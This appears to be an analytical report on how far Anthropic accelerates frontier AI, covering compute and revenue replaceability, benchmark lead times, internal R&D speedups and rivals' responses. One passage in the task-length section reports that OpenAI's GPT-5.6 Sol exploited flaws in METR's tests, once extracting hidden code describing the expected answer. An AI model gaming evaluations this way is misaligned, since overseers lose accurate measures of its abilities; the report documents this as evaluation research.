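The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only what the cloud companies pass on to it. If a quarter of Anthropic's sales still go through cloud companies, and those companies keep 20% to 40% of the price, deducting their cut would lower the $65 billion to between $58 billion and $62 billion, which would still put Anthropic well ahead.

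OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. Before this year's boom, it had been growing about 3.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That pace would have taken it from $21 billion to about $43 billion by the end of July or $47 billion by the end of August. Its actual revenue was $3 billion to $7 billion lower. Anthropic's revenue grew by $56 billion in the same months. If OpenAI would otherwise have stayed on its old trend, Anthropic took at most about an eighth of that growth from OpenAI.

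That probably overstates how much Anthropic created its own market, because OpenAI might have grown much faster than its old trend without Anthropic. Revenue took off, You and Bye suggest, because coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025. OpenAI sells coding agents too, so programmers who wanted one would eventually have used another if Claude hadn't been available.

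Even a short wait makes a large difference in a market growing this fast. Suppose that without Anthropic, total revenue would have followed the same path one month later, and OpenAI would have had all of it. The two companies' combined revenue has been growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year, so one month earlier it was about $89 billion. OpenAI would then have had $49 billion more than it really did, or 75% of Anthropic's $65 billion. The calculation gives these values of r:

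| Delay without Anthropic | OpenAI's run rate in August 2026 | Replacement share of customers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $105 billion | 1 |
| 1 month | $89 billion | 0.75 |
| 2 months | $75 billion | 0.54 |
| 3 months | $63 billion | 0.36 |

This is crude, since it ignores Google and assumes the delay would have affected everything OpenAI sells. But it shows that almost every Claude customer could eventually have gone to a rival, even though rivals would have earned much less on any given date. The missing revenue matters because labs use revenue to pay for chips.

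These customers could easily have gone elsewhere. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing power, but its customers can leave at any time. But rivals would have needed enough chips to serve them, and Google's limits on Meta suggest that Google had few to spare. Google could have served many more people with the TPUs it sold to Anthropic.

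Many companies pay for more than one lab's models. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Claude, although all three develop AI themselves. Corporate card companies such as Ramp can see which of their clients pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. A large overlap would show that firms don't have to choose, but Claude could still be taking revenue from OpenAI, because a firm could keep its ChatGPT subscriptions and move nearly all its programming work to Claude. A better test would compare each firm's spending on OpenAI before and after it started using Claude.

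### Whether the money would have gone to another lab

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also supply its cloud computing, so much of the money they put in comes back to them as payment. They want customers for their data centers, so if Anthropic had stayed small, they would have had good reason to finance another lab or spend more on their own labs.

Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are arranging money for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion went toward a gigawatt for Anthropic. If Anthropic did not exist, Apollo and Blackstone could have lent more to OpenAI, but only if OpenAI had wanted more chips and looked able to pay for them.

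Ordinary investors sometimes choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened. Axios attributed this to OpenAI's huge spending on computing power, and contrasted that spending with Anthropic's discipline. The contrast looks dated now that Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it suggests that some of the money going into Anthropic would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

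Anthropic can also make it easier for rivals to raise money. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, predicted that investors would use Anthropic's gross margin as a benchmark for OpenAI's stock market listing. It expected bad news in either company's prospectus to affect the other's value immediately. If good news spreads the same way, investors who see Anthropic making money from Claude will pay more for OpenAI's shares too. The replacement share leaves out this effect because it measures only where Anthropic's own money would have gone.

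PitchBook also calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would make sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The entire generative AI market had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, according to an estimate from the research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye. So Anthropic couldn't justify its valuation even by taking every customer its rivals had. Its investors were betting on a much larger market, and most of them could have made a similar bet on OpenAI or Google.

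Not all of Anthropic's investors would otherwise have funded a rival lab. Someone who buys Anthropic shares in its stock market listing might otherwise have bought shares in a bank. But capital may not be what limits the labs at present. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI while Anthropic prepared to sell shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing power. If chips are scarcer than capital, OpenAI would mostly use another $10 billion to bid more for chips that others also want.

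### A range for each resource

These ranges are judgments about what rivals would have had at about the same date if Anthropic had stayed small.

| Resource | Replacement share (r) |
|---|---|
| Chips that already exist | 0.4–0.85 |
| Chips that suppliers make to order | 0.3–0.7 |
| Customers' spending | 0.35–0.75 |
| Capital | 0.6–0.9 |

The low end for existing chips is close to 38%, the share of other new capacity that rivals took in 2025. The high end holds only if OpenAI, Google and Meta would have outbid nearly everyone else, which is plausible because Google has been so short of chips. A value near 1 is hard to believe when so many other companies rent chips.

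Without Anthropic's orders, suppliers might have made 60% to 90% as many made-to-order chips, and rival labs might have taken 50% to 80% of those. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.3 to about 0.7. The first range is less certain because it depends on how quickly memory makers and packaging plants can expand.

The range for customers assumes a delay of one to three months. Over several years the figure would probably rise toward 0.9, as rivals' products caught up and the market grew more slowly. Capital has the highest range because so many of Anthropic's investors and lenders also do business with other labs, but it has the least direct evidence.

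A simple average of these figures would count some of the same effect twice, because customers and investors affect research largely by paying for chips. For computing power as a whole, 0.6 is a reasonable middle value, with a range from 0.3 to 0.85. If Anthropic has a fifth of the labs' research input and b is 0.5, the slowdown formula gives about 4% at 0.6, 7% at 0.3 and 1.5% at 0.85.

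## The record of model capabilities with Anthropic's models removed

The estimates so far start from resources such as chips and money. Another approach is to list the models that were the best in the world when they came out, remove Anthropic's, and measure how long another lab took to reach the same scores. If Anthropic only ever followed other labs, removing its models would not change when the best scores were first reached.

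The test is fair only under the leader-only picture, in which the frontier is whatever the best lab has. Like any estimate from lead times, it relies on models that rivals built while Anthropic existed. It therefore doesn't account for what the rivals learned from Claude or what they would have done with Anthropic's chips, and it can't show which matters more.

### Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index

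The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and designed the scale so that ten points should mean the same improvement anywhere on it. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

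With Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, the test goes like this:

1. Take every model released from January 2025 to August 13, 2026 that scored higher than all earlier models. There are eleven.
2. Delete Anthropic's. There is only one, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on its release on June 9, 2026.
3. Find the first later model from another lab with at least that score, and count the days between the two releases.

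No rival had matched Fable 5 by August 13, 65 days later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came closest, with 161.1 in July. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then easily passed Fable 5, with 166. A rival therefore took more than two months to match Fable 5, but less than about five, because OpenAI had moved on from Astra to GPT-6.2 by November.

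The same steps work for the other labs. The waits below are this report's own calculations from Epoch's scores and release dates, not figures Epoch has published.

| Lab | Records, January 2025 to August 2026 | Wait until another lab matched them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.4 to 7.1 months (median 3.5) |
| Google | 2 | 0.5 and 0.8 months |
| Anthropic | 1 | More than 2.1 months |

On this measure, OpenAI did far more than Anthropic to set the frontier. Removing Anthropic's models changes nothing in the record until June 2026.

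Even the two-month wait overstates Anthropic's lead. Fable 5 beat the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, by only 0.8 points. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it gains 0.8 points in about three weeks. Without Fable 5, the best released model in July would have been very slightly worse. For comparison, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026.

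Anthropic may not have taken the lead with Fable 5. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, and Epoch recalculates every score when it adds new models and tests. At one point Fable 5 led 161 to 160, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead in about two years. In another version of the data, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Fable 5 has 161.0. With those scores, Anthropic set no records after 2024 and the test shows no delay.

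That version comes from the closest published equivalent of this test, in which Epoch measured how long each leading model stayed on top before any other model, including one from the same company, overtook it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, lasted a median of about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days. But many of them lost first place to a newer model from the same company. On the September scores, the company in first place changed only five times between January 2025 and June 2026.

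Two of the earlier leading models were Anthropic's. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024, and OpenAI matched it in 40 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead in June 2024, and OpenAI matched it in 84 days. When Anthropic made Claude 3 Opus, it was close in size to the small Anthropic in the main counterfactual, so a company of that size could briefly lead. It could hardly have built Fable 5, though, so the 2026 record depended on Anthropic's growth more than the first 2024 record did.

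### The lab in second place

OpenAI set four records between December 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic was the first other lab to match each one, taking between one and a half and four months.

Without Anthropic, OpenAI's lead would have lasted much longer. No other lab would have matched GPT-5.2 Pro's December 2025 score until seven months later, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By mid-August, no lab other than Anthropic had matched GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out in March.

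A company with a seven-month lead can take its time. If OpenAI speeds up when a rival gets close, Anthropic could have caused OpenAI to set some of its records earlier. The leave-out test counts all of those records as evidence that Anthropic made no difference. Test scores can't show whether OpenAI responded this way, because that depends on how it made its decisions.

### Task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

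Anthropic looks much stronger here. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had about 6.6 hours, and its GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, had about 6.5. METR estimates that horizons have been doubling every 129 days, according to Metavert. At that rate, the step from 6.6 to 12.0 hours, which is 0.87 of a doubling, would take about 112 days, or 3.7 months. With METR's range of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time, the lead is between 3.0 and 4.5 months. These conversions are again original calculations.

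The actual wait for a rival is harder to establish. METR has no figure for GPT-5.5. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, but the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating (METR, 2026). Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in that setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The 12-hour figure is also uncertain. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a modeling mistake. According to METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less, and modeling choices affect results more as models master the existing tasks. When METR added a figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the test can't reliably measure a large lead by a better model.

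METR's newer tasks are meant to help with this. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

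The two series rank Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex differently. Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points lower on the ECI, but METR measured its time horizon as nearly twice as long. The most likely reason is that METR mostly tests software work, which is what Claude does best. Together, the series suggest that without Anthropic's models, released frontier models would have been zero to four months behind where they were, with the larger delays only in software and only while Anthropic led.

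On a third index, the answer changed within about a month. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index in late October 2026. In November it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 65, and OpenAI's best model second. The leave-out test would therefore have shown no delay at the top in October, and a delay that had only just begun in November.

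### Coding, hacking and mathematics

Anthropic's contribution depends a good deal on the field. Lee breaks the ECI into separate scores, which Epoch puts on the same scale as the overall one:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Anthropic's three-point lead in software is worth about two and a half months at the overall rate of progress, and the lead seems to have lasted. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested the latest models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

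A lead in software probably matters more for the pace of AI than the same lead elsewhere, because writing code is a large part of AI research. But a lead in software doesn't mean a model can do a job as well as a good employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

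Anthropic's largest measured lead was in hacking. An Epoch study summarized in Against Moloch's *AI Radar #31* found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends at turning known software flaws into working attacks, and much better at it than GPT-5.5. It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding new flaws, because Anthropic's program to find them probably also spent much more money.

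Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend doesn't measure its lead over OpenAI. In April 2026, it became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. By December, the institute had found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised its hardest network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. OpenAI had almost certainly passed Mythos Preview's April result by then, so it took at most eight months to catch up, and quite possibly much less.

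Some hacking tests can no longer rank the best models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later Claude is better than Astra, it can only tie on ExploitBench. Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time on ExploitGym, a harder test, so a better model could still score higher there.

Removing Anthropic's models would make little difference to the top results in mathematics. OpenAI's Astra holds the record on the mathematics part of the ECI, with a score of 170. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so this test too has little room left to measure improvement.

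The year's biggest mathematical results came outside benchmarks. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in December. Anthropic's Fable was used to find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July.

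A record of released models can leave out a lot. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture appears in no public ranking, and neither do Anthropic's internal models. Epoch's September table also leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected users. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Anthropic's lead over released rivals began in April rather than June, and the wait was about four months or more. But OpenAI may have had an equally good unreleased model that spring.

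### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see internal models, but METR saw some of the data on Anthropic's. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

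METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

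*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If that was the real reason, Anthropic believes it knows useful things that its rivals haven't worked out. This is slight evidence against replaceability.

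Anthropic's public estimate was lower. Its August risk report said AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version was less definite, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

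Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
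2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and chips for experiments. If both are equally important and the chips don't change, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more, maybe ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. None of these figures is precise, but they all suggest that Anthropic's staff now depend heavily on Claude.

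### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's acceleration adds to its effect on the frontier only if its rivals are accelerating less. The other labs have reported different measures, so their figures are hard to compare with METR's.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the real research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers. OpenAI's researchers have also been using far more AI. According to Epoch AI, the value of their coding agents' work at list prices has recently doubled about every month.

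These results are impressive but well short of what benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from ECI scores. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. METR's assessment of Anthropic also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work in the same way.

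In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and better organization. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

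Those statements are hard to reconcile, though Google's situation could have changed in a few weeks, or AI may have helped for years without the rate of progress rising. Google also had reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious in an interview. The October report was backed by data, so it deserves more weight.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough comparison that treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike. This too is an original calculation:

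| | Points a year, early 2024 to autumn 2025 | Points a year, autumn 2025 to latest record | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 (Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5) | 22 (to Fable 5) | 1.7× |
| OpenAI | 15 (GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro) | 21 (to GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1.4× |

Both later rates overstate each company's pace, because each ends on a record that the company hadn't beaten by mid-August. Even so, OpenAI seems to have sped up almost as much as Anthropic. That fits the drop in METR's estimate for Anthropic from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

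Some of the remaining difference probably comes from Anthropic catching up. In November 2025 its best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A lab that starts behind can improve faster than everyone else for months without speeding up progress at the frontier.

Once a lab has caught up, a modest difference in speed adds up quickly. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI start level, and Anthropic moves at twice the old pace while OpenAI moves at 1.4 times. After a year, Anthropic has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and OpenAI about 17. OpenAI would need another five months to reach the same point, so under the leader-only picture Anthropic would be bringing AI forward by five months, compared with a few weeks on the ECI so far. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 suggests that no such gap had opened by Astra's release.

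## How rivals responded to Claude launches and used Anthropic's work

Whether Claude made OpenAI hurry depends on decisions that its managers took in private. Some of these have since come out in leaked memos, interviews and accounts of staff meetings. They leave little doubt that rivals reacted to Anthropic, but it's much harder to show that the reaction made AI advance faster. Good evidence for that would include most of the following:

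- Someone inside the company, or one of its own documents, names Claude as the reason for a decision.
- A schedule changed, so that work finished earlier than planned.
- The company put more people or chips into AI, rather than moving them from one AI project to another.

A changed launch schedule isn't enough evidence that research sped up, because a rival may have launched a finished model early. The effect of moving people between AI projects is harder to judge, since total effort stays the same but some projects do more than others to speed up later research.

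### OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3

The best-documented case of a competitor's launch changing OpenAI's plans is Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, rather than a launch by Anthropic. On December 1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in a memo to employees. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he postponed other projects, including advertising, and promised that a new reasoning model, which beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests, would be released the following week.

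That model, GPT-5.2, came out on December 11. Sun (2025), citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it later in the month, then moved the date up to December 9. The launch therefore came at most twenty days early.

OpenAI had probably finished building GPT-5.2 before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on the model "for many months," and other executives said customers had been testing it for several weeks (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason the model came out that week.

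An early launch can leave less time for safety testing. Simo said OpenAI released models only when confident it had followed its safety procedures. If OpenAI did shorten the tests, customers got GPT-5.2 sooner, but the company's researchers already had it.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested that the code red would do more than change launch dates. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that a big part of it was "starting to push on the rate at which we see improvement" in certain areas. If this worked, it would have sped up development, but mostly by concentrating staff and chips OpenAI already had, which is also how Simo described the code red.

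Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Still, OpenAI plainly had to worry about Google as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic had stayed small, OpenAI would have felt less pressure that winter, though Google would still have put some on it.

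### OpenAI's turn toward coding

By March 2026, OpenAI's managers were worried about Anthropic. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Simo told a company-wide meeting that Anthropic's recent gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI was acting "as if it's a code red." She wanted the company to drop "side quests" and focus on coding tools and business customers. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were already choosing what to cut. This is very direct evidence of a reaction, because a senior manager named Anthropic while explaining the change to the staff who had to carry it out.

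Simo gave other reasons that month. On March 19, OpenAI confirmed that it would combine ChatGPT, its browser and Codex, its coding agent, in a single desktop app. (A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write, run and fix code with little supervision.) Reuters' *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience* (2026) quotes an internal note in which Simo told employees that OpenAI had spread its efforts across too many apps. TechSpot reported a public post in which she said it was important to double down on new bets like Codex when they start to work. Both reasons could be true while OpenAI was also losing business customers to Claude.

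OpenAI's turn had begun before the March meeting. Kahn notes that OpenAI had an early lead in coding until Claude became more popular with businesses, and that it no doubt hoped to win some of them back with GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex on February 2, and Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) notes that it advertised Codex instead of ChatGPT at the Super Bowl. By the time of the March reports, more than two million people were using Codex each week, about four times as many as in January. Claude Code's success may well explain much of the turn.

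The clearest sign that OpenAI moved resources was its decision to close Sora, its video generator. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that the company announced this on March 24, the same day it pulled back from handling purchases inside ChatGPT. *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (Heath, 2026), which is based partly on interviews with the leaders of the Codex team, describes OpenAI as winding down side projects to shift resources to Codex.

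Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) mentions pressure from Anthropic as one reason for the closure. But OpenAI might have closed Sora anyway. Its daily users had peaked at around a million and then fallen by more than half, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Closing Sora freed computing power worth roughly 0.7% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, if Sora cost about $1 million a day to run. That figure comes from Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). Semafor cites a Forbes estimate of $15 million a day, but the lower figure is probably closer for March, because Sora had lost many users by then.

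If OpenAI had put all of that into research, and research took half of its computing budget, as it did in 2025, its research compute would have grown by about 1.5%. OpenAI had roughly 27% of the five big labs' research compute, so with b at 0.5, the slowdown formula, used in reverse to measure a gain, implies that the frontier would advance by less than one extra day a year. With the Forbes figure, it would advance by about eleven extra days a year.

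Even the smaller number may be too high, since OpenAI reportedly used Sora's chips to run a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The closure could still have helped in other ways. Former employees told the Journal that computing power had shifted unpredictably between teams. If fear of Anthropic made OpenAI fix this, its researchers could have got more done with the same chips.

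OpenAI couldn't easily have added many chips at short notice, however worried it was. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April memo that attacked Anthropic unusually sharply that capacity rather than demand was the company's biggest bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. In the short run, a lab in that position can mostly just decide which of its projects won't get the chips they need.

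OpenAI's release dates show no speedup after the March meeting either. The company released a new numbered model about every 44 days from GPT-5.2 in December to GPT-5.5 in late April, then took at least 69 days to release GPT-5.6. But research that began in March might not have reached customers until GPT-6, later in the year.

### Launches on the same day

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*, 2026). OpenAI's launch came minutes after Anthropic's (Ropek, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, 2026). OODA Loop described OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Claude's.

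The timing was probably deliberate, because two companies rarely make announcements within minutes of each other by accident. But OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.3-Codex well before that morning, so either company would have moved its announcement by a few days at most.

Launches in the same week are even weaker evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, one week after Anthropic's newest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). When a company launches a model every 44 days, about a third of dates fall within a week of one of its launches. OpenAI was also reportedly running GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, before it announced Sora's closure in March.

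### Cybersecurity models after Mythos

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, trained to refuse fewer requests from people who defend computer systems. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called it OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* said the timing was impossible to understand without reference to Anthropic.

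OpenAI, however, said it released the model to prepare for more capable models of its own, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026). In February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, it had already started the program through which it offered the model. A week is long enough to adapt an existing model or bring forward an announcement, but not to build a new frontier model.

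GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 in a limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source who said it was roughly as capable as Mythos, though one major test put Mythos narrowly ahead. It too was an existing model, GPT-5.5, with fewer restrictions. OpenAI can't have begun building Spud in response to the Mythos announcement, since Spud was reportedly running by March.

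This case fits replaceability better than the idea that Anthropic sped OpenAI up. OpenAI was already close behind, and Mythos at most hurried OpenAI's decision to give some customers access to what it already had. It is less clear how close OpenAI was, because Epoch AI found Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into working attacks.

### Google and Meta try to catch up

In April 2026, The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a special team to improve Gemini's coding ability. According to heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, DeepMind did so because people there were increasingly convinced that Anthropic's coding tools were better. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that the team's leader, Sebastian Borgeaud, had previously run pre-training, the first stage of building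 Google's models. It also reports that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin told staff they had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and required every engineer working on Gemini to use Google's internal coding agents for complex tasks.

Google meant the team to be temporary, but a few months later it was still trying to catch Anthropic. It made the team permanent and gave it a wider job that included improving how Google's models make presentations, The Information reported.

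This is good evidence that Google reacted, but it seems to have moved people from other AI work rather than adding many. DeepMind reported steady progress in October, which suggests that six months of effort hadn't obviously changed its overall pace. However, the coding team could have been part of the better organization that DeepMind credited for Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of the benefit may also be hidden from outsiders. Google trained coding models on its private code, so it can't release them, but they could still help its engineers build the models it does release.

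Meta added more people to AI than Google appears to have. In March 2026, it moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that produces training data for its models, according to coderbyheart's blog post *Facebook changed the way we build frontends*, which cites the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Many had worked in areas such as Instagram and advertising. Their new job was to write hard programming problems and tests for the answers, and to grade code written by AI.

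That summer, Meta vice president Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week as part of a push to use MetaCode, its in-house coding agent. He also encouraged them to fix the agent's mistakes. Saba said their use and feedback had already improved the coding of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, according to The Information. On August 5, Meta released Muse Code, its first public coding agent.

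It's less clear that Anthropic caused this. Reporters describe Meta as chasing both Anthropic and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026) notes that Meta had brought in Alexandr Wang a year earlier, when Mark Zuckerberg saw that the company's AI work was falling behind. Meta would probably have made a large effort to catch OpenAI even if Anthropic had stayed small. Meta was also behind the frontier, so under the leader-only picture its extra effort wouldn't make AI advance faster unless it caught up or worried the leader into moving faster.

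The grades below are for evidence that Claude made a rival develop AI faster, which is harder to show than that the rival noticed Claude.

| Case | Who named Anthropic as the reason | Schedule | People and chips | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code red, December 2025 | Nobody; the main reason was Google | Launch up to 20 days early | Shifted | None |
| Same-day launches, February 2026 | Outside observers | Perhaps a few days | No known change | Very weak |
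| OpenAI's turn toward coding, March 2026 | A senior manager | No known change | Mostly shifted | Moderate |
| OpenAI's cyber models, April and May 2026 | Outside observers | No known change | Probably few | Weak |
| Google's coding team, April 2026 | People inside Google, by report | No known change | Mostly shifted | Moderate |
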